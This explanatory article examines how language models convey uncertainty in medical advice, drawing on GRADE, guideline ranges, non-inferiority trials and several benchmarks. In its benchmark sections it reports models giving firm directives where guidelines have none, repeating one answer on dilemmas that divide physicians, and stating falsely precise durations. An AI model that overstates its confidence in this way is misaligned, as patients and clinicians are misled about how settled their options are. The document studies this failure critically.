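# Reporting uncertainty honestly in medical recommendations from language models

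## What is uncertain in a medical recommendation

A medical recommendation is advice to take a specific action for someone's health, such as starting a drug, ordering a scan or waiting a week. Doctors and expert panels give such advice, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give it to both patients and clinicians. Much of this advice rests on incomplete knowledge. Reporting uncertainty means telling readers how complete that knowledge is, so that they can distinguish settled questions from open ones.

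Suppose someone asks a model how many days of antibiotics a patient with pneumonia should take, and it replies "7 days". If the guideline for this infection accepts anything from 5 to 7 days, the reply falls within it, and a doctor might well have given the same one. Four separate things about the recommendation could still be uncertain.

Studies may not settle how long a treatment should last. Researchers usually compare a few fixed lengths, which leaves a range of acceptable lengths rather than a single best day to stop. The trials may also be small, or may have enrolled healthier people than the person asking.

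The question leaves out the patient's age, whether the fever has gone, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and whether their immune system is weak. Any of these facts could change the answer, perhaps to a duration outside the 5 to 7 days.

The patient's preferences are also uncertain, and patients can want different treatment without making a medical mistake. Someone who gets sick from antibiotics may prefer the shortest safe course, while someone who relapsed last winter may prefer two more days of tablets for reassurance.

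Finally, the model may get the guideline wrong. For example, it may give the figure from an older edition or for a different infection, and a reader who sees only "7 days" could not tell.

Each of these doubts has its own remedy. Only better trials will strengthen the evidence, but asking the patient may supply missing facts or reveal their preferences, and anyone can check the model's memory of a guideline by opening it. The doubts also vary independently. A model may reproduce a recommendation accurately or garble it, whatever the quality of the trials behind it. So if a model adds only "I am 80% sure" to "7 days", the reader cannot tell whether the figure refers to the trials or to the model's memory.

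### Guidelines and the GRADE system

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for the care of patients with a given condition. A panel, usually convened by a medical society or health agency, writes them after gathering the research and weighing the benefits and harms of the options. Clinicians may depart from the recommendations when they have a reason to.

Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), whose central idea is to judge certainty of evidence separately from strength of recommendation. Certainty of evidence is how confident the panel is that the studies show the true effect, and strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel advises the action. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, on weaning patients off a class of sedatives, gives both with each recommendation. Where its panel had only its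 own agreement as a basis, it wrote "Clinical Consensus" instead of a certainty rating.

Certainty usually has four levels. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of self-care for jaw-joint disorders, explains them by how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate. At high certainty, the reviewers are very confident that the two are close. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could differ substantially. At low certainty, it may well differ substantially, and at very low certainty, it probably does.

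Panels reach a rating in steps, which *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a guideline for relatives of people with disease of the aorta, sets out. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, starts at low. The panel then takes off one or two levels for serious problems of five kinds:

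- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how the researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, where the studies disagree with each other
- indirectness, where the studies concern different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones at issue
- imprecision, where the margin of error is wide
- publication bias, where unwelcome results probably stayed in a drawer

Observational evidence can also move up, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

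In the antibiotic case, suppose three randomised trials compare 5 days with 7. The rating starts at high. If the trials enrolled only people well enough to stay at home, and the guideline is for hospital patients, the panel may lower the rating one level for indirectness. If so few patients relapsed that the results fit both "no difference" and "5 days is clearly worse", it may lower the rating another level for imprecision, leaving it at low. Panels rate each outcome separately, so the same trials can give moderate certainty about cure and low certainty about a rare side effect.

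A recommendation is either strong or conditional (many panels call the second kind weak). Guyatt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Core GRADE 7* how a panel uses the evidence to choose between the two. The panel starts with what is known about patients' values and preferences and, for each outcome, sets the smallest difference that patients would consider important. If one extra relapse in a thousand would not matter to patients, a difference of that size should not decide the recommendation. The panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary considerations.

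The table shows side by side what the two levels mean in practice. It draws on the benzodiazepine guideline and the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, which concerns the slow failure of transplanted lungs.

| | Strong | Conditional (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of benefit and harm | One clearly outweighs the other | Closely balanced |
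| Typical wording | "We recommend"; "clinicians should" | "We suggest"; "clinicians can consider" |
| Informed patients | All or almost all would follow the advice | Most would, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinicians | Give most patients the recommended care | Expect different choices, and take time to decide together with the patient |

A conditional label partly means that the panel expects sensible patients to choose differently depending on their values. A model that changes "we suggest" to "you should" presents one choice as right for all of them.

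The two scales tend to move together. Guyatt and colleagues advise panels to make strong recommendations, in general, only when certainty is high or moderate, and to keep to conditional ones when it is low "under all but special circumstances". The Brazilian Society of Anesthesiology's *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies* gives an idea of those circumstances: a clear benefit, minimal risk, low cost, or the lack of a safe alternative. For example, when patients on a blood thinner are bleeding into the brain, few doctors would agree to a trial that withheld the antidote from half of them, so good evidence may never arrive. The panel still has to advise something, and when patients are likely to die without prompt treatment, it can strongly recommend treatment based on weak studies.

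Good evidence can also lead to a conditional recommendation. Large, careful trials may establish that a drug prevents a few heart attacks and causes about as many serious bleeds. The recommendation is still conditional, because people weigh those two events differently. The strength of a recommendation and the quality of its evidence can't be inferred from each other, but a patient who hears only "this is strongly recommended" will reasonably assume that the studies behind it are strong, even when they are weak.

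### Doubts that a question can remove

Reducible uncertainty is the kind a model could remove by asking for a missing fact. For example, a model that cannot tell whether amoxicillin is safe for a patient can ask about a penicillin allergy. Irreducible uncertainty remains however many questions the model asks in the conversation, such as uncertainty about what a chest X-ray would show.

Researchers use the second term, irreducible uncertainty, in two ways. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew up principles for medical chatbots with the help of physicians. They call uncertainty irreducible when resolving it takes an in-person examination, measurement or test. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing models, uses the word only for genuine medical ambiguity. Both uses fit the definition above, since a chat can't resolve either kind of uncertainty, but they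 call for different replies. If a test would help, a useful reply names it. Under one of the *ClinAlign* principles, a model should admit that it cannot examine anyone, avoid a definitive diagnosis or dose, and offer a concrete, low-risk way to find out more. If the science itself is unsettled, the patient will face the same uncertainty after any tests.

Disagreement among physicians grading a model's answers seems to be a poor measure of how unsettled the medical science is. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked at cases in which two or more physicians had judged whether an answer met a given criterion, and found a split in 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. This suggests that some of the disagreement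 would disappear if the conversation included the missing facts. The evidence is limited, because the physicians were grading answers rather than choosing treatments, and the missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

A model can partly reduce uncertainty about a patient's values by asking what matters most to them, though many patients need to hear the options before they know. A model's doubt about its own memory is neither reducible nor irreducible uncertainty as clinicians use those terms, because it concerns the model and not the case. The model can resolve that doubt by checking the guideline, but not by asking the patient.

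### How a language model produces its answer

Many people already rely on these answers. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to find the cause of symptoms and 22% to learn about treatments. In a May survey by KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier, and 44% of all adults doubted that they could tell true AI health information from false. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Gallup reported in April 2026 that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a health professional because of the AI's answer. Among US physicians, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician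 Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% used AI for at least one task in their practice. For summaries of research and standards of care, the use closest to the antibiotic question, the share was 39%, three times that of 2024. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* relays an NBC News figure that about 65% of US doctors use a single medical chatbot, OpenEvidence, but a physician survey cited by Borgohain and Mariathas put the share at 45%.

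A language model is trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every candidate, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "take the antibiotic for" the model assigns "7" a probability of 55% and "5" a probability of 40%. If it picks "7", the reader sees "7 days", just as they would if the probabilities had been 99% and 1%.

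Fluent text from a language model doesn't by itself show doubt. A person who is guessing often slows down or trails off, and listeners notice, but a model writes its guesses as fluently as its best-founded statements. Showing the probabilities it assigns to possible next words would help only so far, because they depend on the text the model learned from as well as on the facts. If people repeat "7 days" out of habit on thousands of web pages, "7" becomes a likely next word whatever the trials found. Developers can train models to write "the evidence here is limited" more often, but models generate those words the same way as any others, so somebody has to check that they appear in the right places.

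Many products now search the literature before they answer. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians draws on peer-reviewed sources and cites them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This can greatly reduce errors from faulty recall, but it can't make the evidence from a weak trial stronger or supply missing facts about the patient, such as a penicillin allergy.

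### No more confidence than the grounds allow, and no less

False precision means stating a recommendation more exactly or more firmly than the evidence allows. For example, a model might write "take it for 7 days" when the guideline accepts 5 to 7, or "you need this scan" when the panel only suggested it. False precision is easy to miss because the answer is often not wrong. Seven days is within the guideline's range, so a test that checks only whether the answer is acceptable will pass it.

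Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model says in a hundred cases that it is 90% sure of the duration a guideline recommends, about ninety of its answers should match the guideline. Calibration can therefore be judged only across many answers. It also depends on what the confidence is about, so a model could be perfectly calibrated about what guidelines advise and still leave readers greatly overestimating the strength of the evidence behind that advice.

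To report uncertainty honestly, a model should express as much confidence as its grounds allow, and no more. Developers accept, at least as a goal, that a model should not sound too confident. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among its aims, and the physicians who review the company's model answers flag those that sound too sure. Expressing too little confidence gets less attention but matters as much. Someone with crushing chest pain needs to read "call an ambulance now", and a paragraph on the limits of remote diagnosis could dangerously delay them. In the antibiotic example, "7 days" alone is too definite, but "it depends, ask your doctor" is too vague, because the panel accepted only courses of 5 to 7 days for the patients its guideline covers.

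## Deciding whether a question has a settled answer

How firm a reply should be depends first on how the guideline panel handled the question. The panel may have told readers to do one specific thing, accepted several options, or declined to advise. Another panel may contradict it, or the choice may depend on what the patient values. Each case calls for a different reply, so the model, or the software around it, has to classify the question before answering.

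### Sorting the question

Deciding whether a question is settled has to start from the current guideline for the patient's country, because a model may have learned an old one. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tests language models on Australian health rules, asked 28 models about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. When given the text of the current rule, all 28 got it right. If the advice also depends on a fact the user has left out, such as the patient's age, the model should ask for it first.

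Many questions have a settled answer. For example, under the Australian guideline, an Aboriginal teenager who has had one episode of acute rheumatic fever, without heart disease, needs preventive antibiotics for at least five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. A reply should state that rule and its conditions plainly, without a general disclaimer, which would suggest a doubt that the guideline panel did not have.

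When a panel accepts several options, as with 5 to 7 days of antibiotics for pneumonia, the reply should give them all and explain what would favour each. The same applies to many questions about how soon to see a doctor. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted descriptions of symptoms into four levels of urgency, from watching at home to going to the emergency department now. A case could be given two neighbouring levels if both were defensible, and 170 of the 697 cases with an agreed label were. Someone on the border between "within weeks" and "within 24–48 hours" should be told both, along with the symptoms that would call for the earlier visit.

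Panels sometimes review the evidence and decline to recommend anything. Suppose a panel writing an immunisation handbook finds too little evidence to advise for or against an extra vaccine dose in some group of patients. A model can still answer a question about the dose usefully by reporting that finding and then what researchers do know about the benefits and harms, without recommending for or against it.

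Guidelines also have gaps. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) describe a man recovering from pneumonia who is eager to go home, but whose latest blood test shows a small rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. They chose such cases because guidelines offer limited direction or the evidence does not quite fit the patient. A model can still give advice in these cases, as long as it presents the advice as a judgement and not as a rule.

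Conflicting guidelines often come from different countries. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) describes how imaging for suspected stroke varies by country. US protocols put a CT scan first, to rule out bleeding quickly so that doctors can start clot-dissolving treatment. French and Korean pathways favour early MRI, which shows more about the cause and likely outcome. A reply should lead with the protocol that applies where the user works and mention that other countries do it differently. If the country is unclear, the model should ask.

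Questions that depend on values are the hardest to sort because they can look like questions about evidence. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a baby born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator two days later, with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Hospital policy and state law permit the team either to continue intensive care or to take out the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Better survival figures would help the parents, but they would still have to decide how to weigh a life with severe disability against weeks of painful procedures. The parents have asked the team to continue. A reply should start from that wish and explain what each course would probably mean for the child, without presenting either as the medically correct one.

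Many conditional recommendations also belong with the value questions, so the model should describe the choice as well as the panel's suggestion. A question can fall into two groups, as when two panels read the same trials but disagree about how much a side effect matters.

### Directives where the guideline has none

Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, built a direct test of this step into *AusClinBench*. The benchmark has 142 questions on drug subsidies, billing, professional obligations, urgent referral, and immunisation and screening. Each has one checkable answer, and software marks a reply correct only if it matches the key exactly. Epstein tested the 28 models between July and October 2026, including recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

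Five of the questions are about equipoise. The immunisation guideline gives no directive on them, and the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Epstein paired each with a settled question on the same topic. To score on a pair, a model had to withhold a directive on the open question and give a firm answer to the settled one, so a model that was always firm or always declined would fail.

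Models gave a directive in 115 of 140 answers (82%) to the five open questions. Each open question was paired with a settled one, and models got both right in only 23 of the 140 pairs (16%). Of the 25 answers that withheld a directive, 23 came from models that also gave the right directive on the paired settled question. The failures were overwhelmingly on the open questions. Ignorance of vaccines is an unlikely explanation, because the same models answered the settled immunisation and screening questions correctly 88% of the time.

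The models were also instructed to mark the answer as an abstention when the rules "genuinely do not let you answer". But they had to reply by filling in named fields, and an empty field may lead a model to enter a value that it would have qualified in ordinary prose.

Five questions on one subject are too few to estimate a rate for medicine as a whole. The 140 answers are 28 responses to each of five questions, so one oddly worded question could move the overall rate by as much as 20 percentage points. Epstein also did not ask clinicians the questions, and some of them might have given a directive as well. He wrote all the keys himself, and no independent clinician had reviewed them.

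Two corrections he reports show that even an expert can easily make mistakes in this sorting. After the first run, he moved one immunisation question from equipoise to settled. He also at first marked 19 models wrong for giving the current rheumatic fever figure of five years, because he had taken the rule from a 2017 review that gave ten. Still, more than four answers in five contain a directive that the guideline lacks, so developers can't assume that a model will identify an open question by itself.

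Models may also favor one country's recommendation when guidelines conflict. Bazerbachi and colleagues wrote 30 brain and spine imaging scenarios in which a US society and a society elsewhere recommend different things. They tested three models, one each from the United States, France and China, without naming a guideline. Each model's answers matched the US recommendation in 27 of the 30 scenarios. Asking in French lowered that only to between 24 and 26. When the prompt named a non-US guideline and told the model to follow it, the models did so correctly in 30% to 37% of cases. Attaching the guideline raised this to between 80% and 90%. The three models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cover more non-US guidelines. But a doctor in France who received the US recommendation, with no mention of a French one, would have had no reason to suspect a conflict.

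Models also seem to make more mistakes on weakly supported recommendations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 94% of questions on American Heart Association guidelines correctly. Its errors clustered where the guideline panel had made a weak recommendation or relied on limited data or expert opinion. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model's uncertainty mirrors the evidence. That seems too generous, because a model can give a wrong answer without expressing doubt, and these are the questions on which readers most need a warning.

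### Ten identical answers to a question that divides doctors

Chandak and colleagues studied the value questions with 50 clinical dilemmas, including the newborn's. Each has two reasonable courses of action that favour different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or avoiding harm. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence. The researchers then put each case once to 25 US physicians and ten times to each of 12 models. They ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes word choice partly random.

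To compare the answers, they used decision entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of choices divides between two options. If a share *p* of the answers favours one option, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy, H, is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly between two options. If physicians split 55 to 45 on a case, H = 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.15, or about 0.99, which is close to the maximum. If a model is asked ten times and recommends the same option each time, H is 0. One different answer in the ten would raise it to 0.47.

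The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. In the middle half of the cases, their splits ranged between about 22 to 3 and 16 to 9. The median entropy was zero for 11 of the 12 models, and a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The average correlation between the physicians' entropy and the models' was −0.005, so the models' recommendations did not vary more in the cases that divided the physicians most.

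The researchers had originally instructed the models to choose one option, which might have forced the consistency, so they removed that instruction and retested ten of the models. About 99% of replies still recommended one of the two courses, and the median entropy stayed at zero. In July 2026 they ran the original test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more consistent than its predecessor, with near-perfect agreement in 46 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2.

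One weakness of this comparison is that it sets one model asked ten times against 25 people asked once each. A single physician who saw the newborn's case ten times might well give the same advice every time, and nobody would call that a fault. The study does establish that asking one model again will not reveal that doctors disagree. The setting is also artificial, since the researchers wrote the cases to leave no obvious third option and little room to defer. In actual use, a model could suggest a second opinion or ask the parents another question.

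The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the values at stake, with both sides counted equally, before recommending one course. A parent may therefore learn that there is another side, but only if they read the whole reply rather than skipping to the recommendation.

### Models that change their advice

Landon and colleagues found much less consistency. They wrote four short hospital cases, each with a yes-or-no question, and put each one to six chatbots five times in March and April 2025, clearing the conversation every time. One case asked whether to give a transfusion to a man with heart failure who had been anaemic throughout his stay. His haemoglobin had been 7 to 7.5, and on the sixth day it was 6.9. Four of the chatbots mostly recommended a transfusion, citing the usual threshold of 7. The other two mostly recommended waiting,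 because he was stable and the extra fluid could strain his heart. Two of the six gave different advice in two of their five runs than in the other three.

The models split three to three on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, and again on whether to send home the man with the raised creatinine. Each model answered each case five times, giving 24 sets of five answers. All five answers matched in 12 sets, six sets split four to one, and six split three to two.

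Models appeared much more consistent in Chandak and colleagues' study than in the hospital study, partly because the two studies counted agreement differently. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time would match on all five runs in about 59% of sets, but on at least nine of ten runs in about 74% of sets, so Chandak and colleagues used the easier standard. Counting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the same model would split three to two in only about 8% of five-run sets, and a quarter of the sets in the hospital study split that way.

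The cases probably matter more. The value dilemmas spell out the medical facts and what the patient or family wants. The hospital prompts are as terse as a busy doctor's and omit details that would affect the decision, such as whether the anaemic man felt breathless. A model can fill those gaps differently on each run. The hospital questions also involve closely balanced risks, whereas a model that leans towards prolonging life, for example, will do so each time a value question comes up.

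Another study of value questions fits this explanation. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 ethical dilemmas, three times each. The models gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases, although the scenarios had a median length of only 18 words. Short prompts alone therefore do not make answers inconsistent. But the researchers set the temperature to 0, which suppresses variation, and three answers are more likely to match than five. The hospital study also used older models, through their public websites and at whatever settings those had. Since neither group ran the other's cases, the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

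The researchers in the hospital study picked questions that had no single correct answer, but none of the six models' answers explicitly mentioned this uncertainty, even those from models that reversed their recommendations. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot popular with US doctors, gave the same recommendation in all five runs of every case, and its directives were the shortest and most authoritative. A doctor who judged the models by consistency and tone would therefore have trusted OpenEvidence most.

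### What repetition and disagreement can reveal

A model can repeat an answer consistently even when the question isn't settled. If it puts 99% of its probability on one option, it will give ten matching answers about nine times in ten, whether that probability comes from large trials or from a habit in its training text. In the value dilemmas, models repeated their answers on cases that split the physicians 16 to 9. The repeated answer may also change from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on 6 of the same 50 cases.

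Agreement between different models is not much safer to rely on. Twenty-five models gave the same superseded vaccine rule. On one of Epstein's billing questions, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that the official schedule contradicted.

In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) asked models to find the correct path through a US lung cancer guideline for 121 patients. The models were right more often when their repeated answers agreed. When a question has a right answer, repeated sampling may therefore measure a model's confidence in its own answer. Whether a question has only one answer has to be decided before using this measure. The study can't show that agreement settles that, because the researchers chose a task in which each patient had one correct path.

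Varying the answer from patient to patient is no better as a way to report disagreement. A model could match a 55 to 45 split among physicians perfectly by recommending one course to 55 patients in a hundred and the other to 45. A researcher who read all hundred replies would see the disagreement, but each patient would see only one firm directive, chosen in effect at random. To be honest with each patient, the model has to state the disagreement in the reply that patient reads.

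Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared chatbots with a team of specialists on brain aneurysms that had not burst. When the case was written in the third person, Gemini tended to recommend treating patients whom the specialists would only have monitored. This tendency disappeared when the same case was told in the patient's voice. In a blog post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers behind the hospital study advise clinicians to ask again or try more than one model. This can expose an unstable answer, but matching replies are not a good reason to trust the answer.

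Models may be better at describing a doubt than at reflecting it in their choices. In *AcuityBench*, five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases and disagreed substantially on 217. The 12 models' answers to those 217 cases were generally more concentrated than the physicians'. Linzmayer and colleagues then showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose one level of urgency. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most divided cases scored its account of the doubt at 4 or 5 out of 5 every time, but agreed with its chosen level in only 10. Seeing the ratings made the explanation much easier, because GPT-5.4 didn't have to detect the disagreement itself, as a model answering a patient would.

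Disagreement among experts is a better sign of an open question than anything in a model's own answers, but it has other causes too. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information was one cause of disagreement among physicians grading chatbot answers. Experts can also apply an undisputed rule differently. In a study by Unell and colleagues, two oncologists who separately traced the same patient through the lung cancer guideline arrived at the same treatment only 64% of the time, although there were just 11 such cases. A split panel is therefore a reason to look for missing facts and reread the guideline before calling a question open. In the value dilemmas, all 25 physicians read the same detailed case, and reviewers had already removed cases that depended mainly on evidence, so a split of 18 to 7 there is much stronger evidence that reasonable doctors would give different advice.

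## Reporting treatment durations that guidelines give as a range

The right way to explain a range of treatment durations depends on where the range came from. "5 to 7 days" might mean that either length is fine, that the right length varies with the patient, or that someone merged the advice of two panels. Guidelines give ranges largely because of how researchers test durations.

### Trials that compare two lengths

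Researchers who hope to shorten a treatment usually run a non-inferiority trial. They randomly assign patients to the standard length or a shorter one, and test whether they can rule out that the shorter course is unacceptably worse. No trial can prove that two courses are exactly equal, because every result has a margin of error. So they set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept in exchange for fewer days of treatment.

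Afterwards they calculate the difference between the groups and a confidence interval around it. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. If the outcome is a bad one, such as death, the shorter course is non-inferior when

upper limit of the interval for (risk with short course − risk with long course) < margin.

The BALANCE trial, reported in *7 versus 14 days of Antibiotic Treatment for Patients with Bloodstream Infections* (Daneman and Fowler, 2025), compared 7 days of antibiotics with 14 in 3,608 patients at 74 hospitals in seven countries. More than half of the patients were in intensive care. The non-inferiority margin was 4 percentage points, so the investigators would accept up to four extra deaths per hundred patients within 90 days with the shorter course. In the 7-day group 14.5% died, against 16.1%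 in the 14-day group, a difference of −1.6 percentage points (95.7% confidence interval −4.0 to 0.8). The results therefore fit anything from four fewer deaths per hundred with the shorter course to just under one more. Seven days was non-inferior because 0.8 is well below 4, but the trial did not establish that the shorter course saves lives, since the interval includes zero.

A finding of non-inferiority depends partly on the margin, which is a judgement. Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking non-inferiority*, call such margins somewhat arbitrary and note that they are typically multiples of 5 percentage points. If the BALANCE investigators had set the margin at half an extra death per hundred patients, the same results would not have shown non-inferiority.

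BALANCE assigned nobody to 10 days of treatment, so it offers no direct evidence about that compromise between 7 and 14 days. If extra treatment never did harm, the risk at 10 days would lie somewhere between the risks at 7 and 14. That assumption is plausible for curing the infection, but antibiotics have side effects, so it may not hold for deaths. The trial also can't show whether 5 days would have been enough. *Possible reluctance to shorten antibiotic duration in Gram-negative bacteremia* reports that 23.1% of patients in the 7-day group got longer treatment. Their doctors may have extended it because they were sicker, so comparing them with the others would be misleading.

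The result applies only to patients like those who took part. The investigators excluded people with severe immune suppression, infections at sites that need prolonged treatment, or *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, a bacterium that can settle on heart valves and in bone. Doctors also kept out a third of the eligible patients (4,532 of 13,597). If those were the patients who worried them most, the people in the trial were at lower risk than average. A model that answers "7 days" to a question about bloodstream infection, without asking which bacterium is causing it, could give someone with *S. aureus* a dangerously short course.

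The same kind of trial can also provide evidence against the shorter course. *Antibiotic Therapy for 6 or 12 Weeks for Prosthetic Joint Infection* (2021) reports DATIPO, a French trial of 410 patients who had had surgery for an infected artificial joint. The investigators set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. The infection persisted or came back in 18.1% of the 6-week group and 9.4% of the 12-week group, a difference of 8.7 points with an interval from 1.8 to 15.6. The upper limit is above 10, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. That alone would not show that 6 weeks is worse, but the lower limit is above zero, which is evidence that it is. The trial can't show where between 6 and 12 weeks further treatment stops helping.

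### Estimating the whole curve

A guideline panel with evidence on only two treatment durations has to judge the others for itself. Quartagno, Walker and colleagues proposed the DURATIONS trial design to reduce this guesswork. It spreads about 500 patients over five to seven evenly spaced durations, then fits a smooth curve that estimates the chance of cure at every duration in between. In 95% of their simulated trials, the curve's average error was no more than about 5 percentage points. Using only three durations gave clearly worse results, and using more than seven gave almost no improvement.

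Quartagno, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, worked out how to get from the curve to a recommendation. Call the chance of cure after D days π(D), the longest duration D_max, and the acceptable loss of cure δ. The target is the shortest D for which

π(D) ≥ π(D_max) − δ.

Suppose the curve shows a chance of cure of 90% after 14 days, 89% after 10, 87% after 7 and 81% after 5. If δ is 5 percentage points, the chance of cure must be at least 85%, so 7 days is the shortest of these four durations that qualifies. If δ is 10 points, 5 days also qualifies. A patient who dreads a relapse and one who gets sick from the tablets could therefore choose different durations from the same curve. In this design, δ can also vary with the duration, since people may accept a larger loss for a much shorter course. Quartagno and colleagues call the resulting line the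 acceptability frontier.

The shortest acceptable duration is an estimate, and the statisticians find its margin of error by resampling the patients at random many times, refitting the curve each time and recording how much the estimate changes. This gives an interval, and they recommend the first whole day above its upper end so that they seldom recommend too short a course. In most simulated scenarios, the design had a better than 90% chance of leading to a recommended duration that was effective enough, but it identified the shortest such duration much less often. Both papers used simulated patients, and a real infection could produce a curve that their model fits badly.

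### Four meanings of a range

Sometimes any duration in the range is acceptable. Suppose trials in urinary infection find that 5 days and 7 days each work as well as 10, and a panel accepts both. A reply can then present 5 to 7 days as a free choice and mention what might affect that choice, such as side effects from the drug. But if the panel accepts 5 days for one class of antibiotic and 7 for the others, the duration depends on the drug, and the assistant should ask which one the patient is taking.

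In other ranges, each end applies to a different kind of patient. *Treatment Duration in Bacterial Prosthetic Joint Infections* (Harrabi, Mamona-Kilu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2013 guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) advised 3 to 6 months of antibiotics for infected artificial joints. The duration depended mainly on the joint, and the standard was about 3 months for a hip and 6 for a knee. Someone with an infected artificial knee who read only "3 to 6 months" could reasonably stop at 3, halfway through the recommended course.

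A panel may also set a minimum duration and a rule for stopping, as US advice does for pneumonia caught outside hospital. PcMed Project's *Guideline for the Treatment of Community-Acquired Pneumonia* gives both the 2019 and 2025 wording. In 2019, doctors were advised to continue treatment until the patient was stable, and for at least 5 days, a strong recommendation based on moderate-quality evidence. In 2025, the American Thoracic Society suggested fewer than 5 days, with a minimum of 3, a conditional recommendation based on low-quality evidence. Signs of stability include settled vital signs, being able to eat and thinking clearly.

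The American Thoracic Society's announcement, *Treatment with antibiotics and steroids in adults with pneumonia* (2025), limits the 3-day minimum to patients whose pneumonia is not severe and whose symptoms improve within three days. I.M. Matters' *Easing away from antibiotics for CAP* (2025) adds that patients treated at home should have no underlying lung disease or other notable risk factors. For people who meet these conditions, even the lower end of "5 to 7 days" is now longer than the society suggests.

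HealthDay's *Few Adults With CAP Meet Eligibility Criteria for Short-Course Antibiotics* (2026) describes a study of 55,517 US adults hospitalised with pneumonia, of whom only 10.1% met the criteria for 3 or 4 days of treatment. Outcomes looked similar after short and long courses, but the estimate for deaths was very imprecise and fits anything from almost no deaths with the short course to more than twice as many as with the long course. Using the new minimum to recommend 3 days for every pneumonia patient would be a worse mistake in a model's answers than still recommending 5 to 7 days.

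Researchers have begun to test stopping rules. Communicable's *Quarterly catch-up (October 2026 edition)* (2026), a podcast from a European infectious disease journal, discusses a trial that tailored the treatment of heart-valve infection to each patient's response, and another that individualised treatment for newborns with suspected sepsis. If guidelines adopt such rules, the answer to more questions about duration will be a rule instead of a fixed number of days.

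Finally, a range may hide a disagreement. When an artificial joint becomes infected soon after surgery, surgeons can often clean it and leave the implant in place, but advice on how long to continue antibiotics afterwards varies widely. Sigmund, Wouthuyzen-Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Debridement, antimicrobial therapy, and implant retention (DAIR) as curative surgical strategy*, summarise the European position. *International Consensus Meeting on Orthopaedic Infection* (2025) compares the 2018 and 2025 editions of an international consensus. A review by Kennedy, Boscainos and Haddad, whose abstract appears in IVTeam's *Length of antibiotic treatment in patients with periprosthetic joint infection*, leans towards shorter courses.

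| Source of the advice | Antibiotics when the implant stays in |
|---|---|
| IDSA guideline, 2013 | About 3 months for a hip, 6 for a knee |
| International consensus, 2018 | At least 6 weeks |
| European position paper, 2025 | 12 weeks in total |
| International consensus, 2025 | At least 12 weeks |
| Kennedy and colleagues' review, 2025 | 6 to 8 weeks may be enough, with thorough surgery and suitable drugs |

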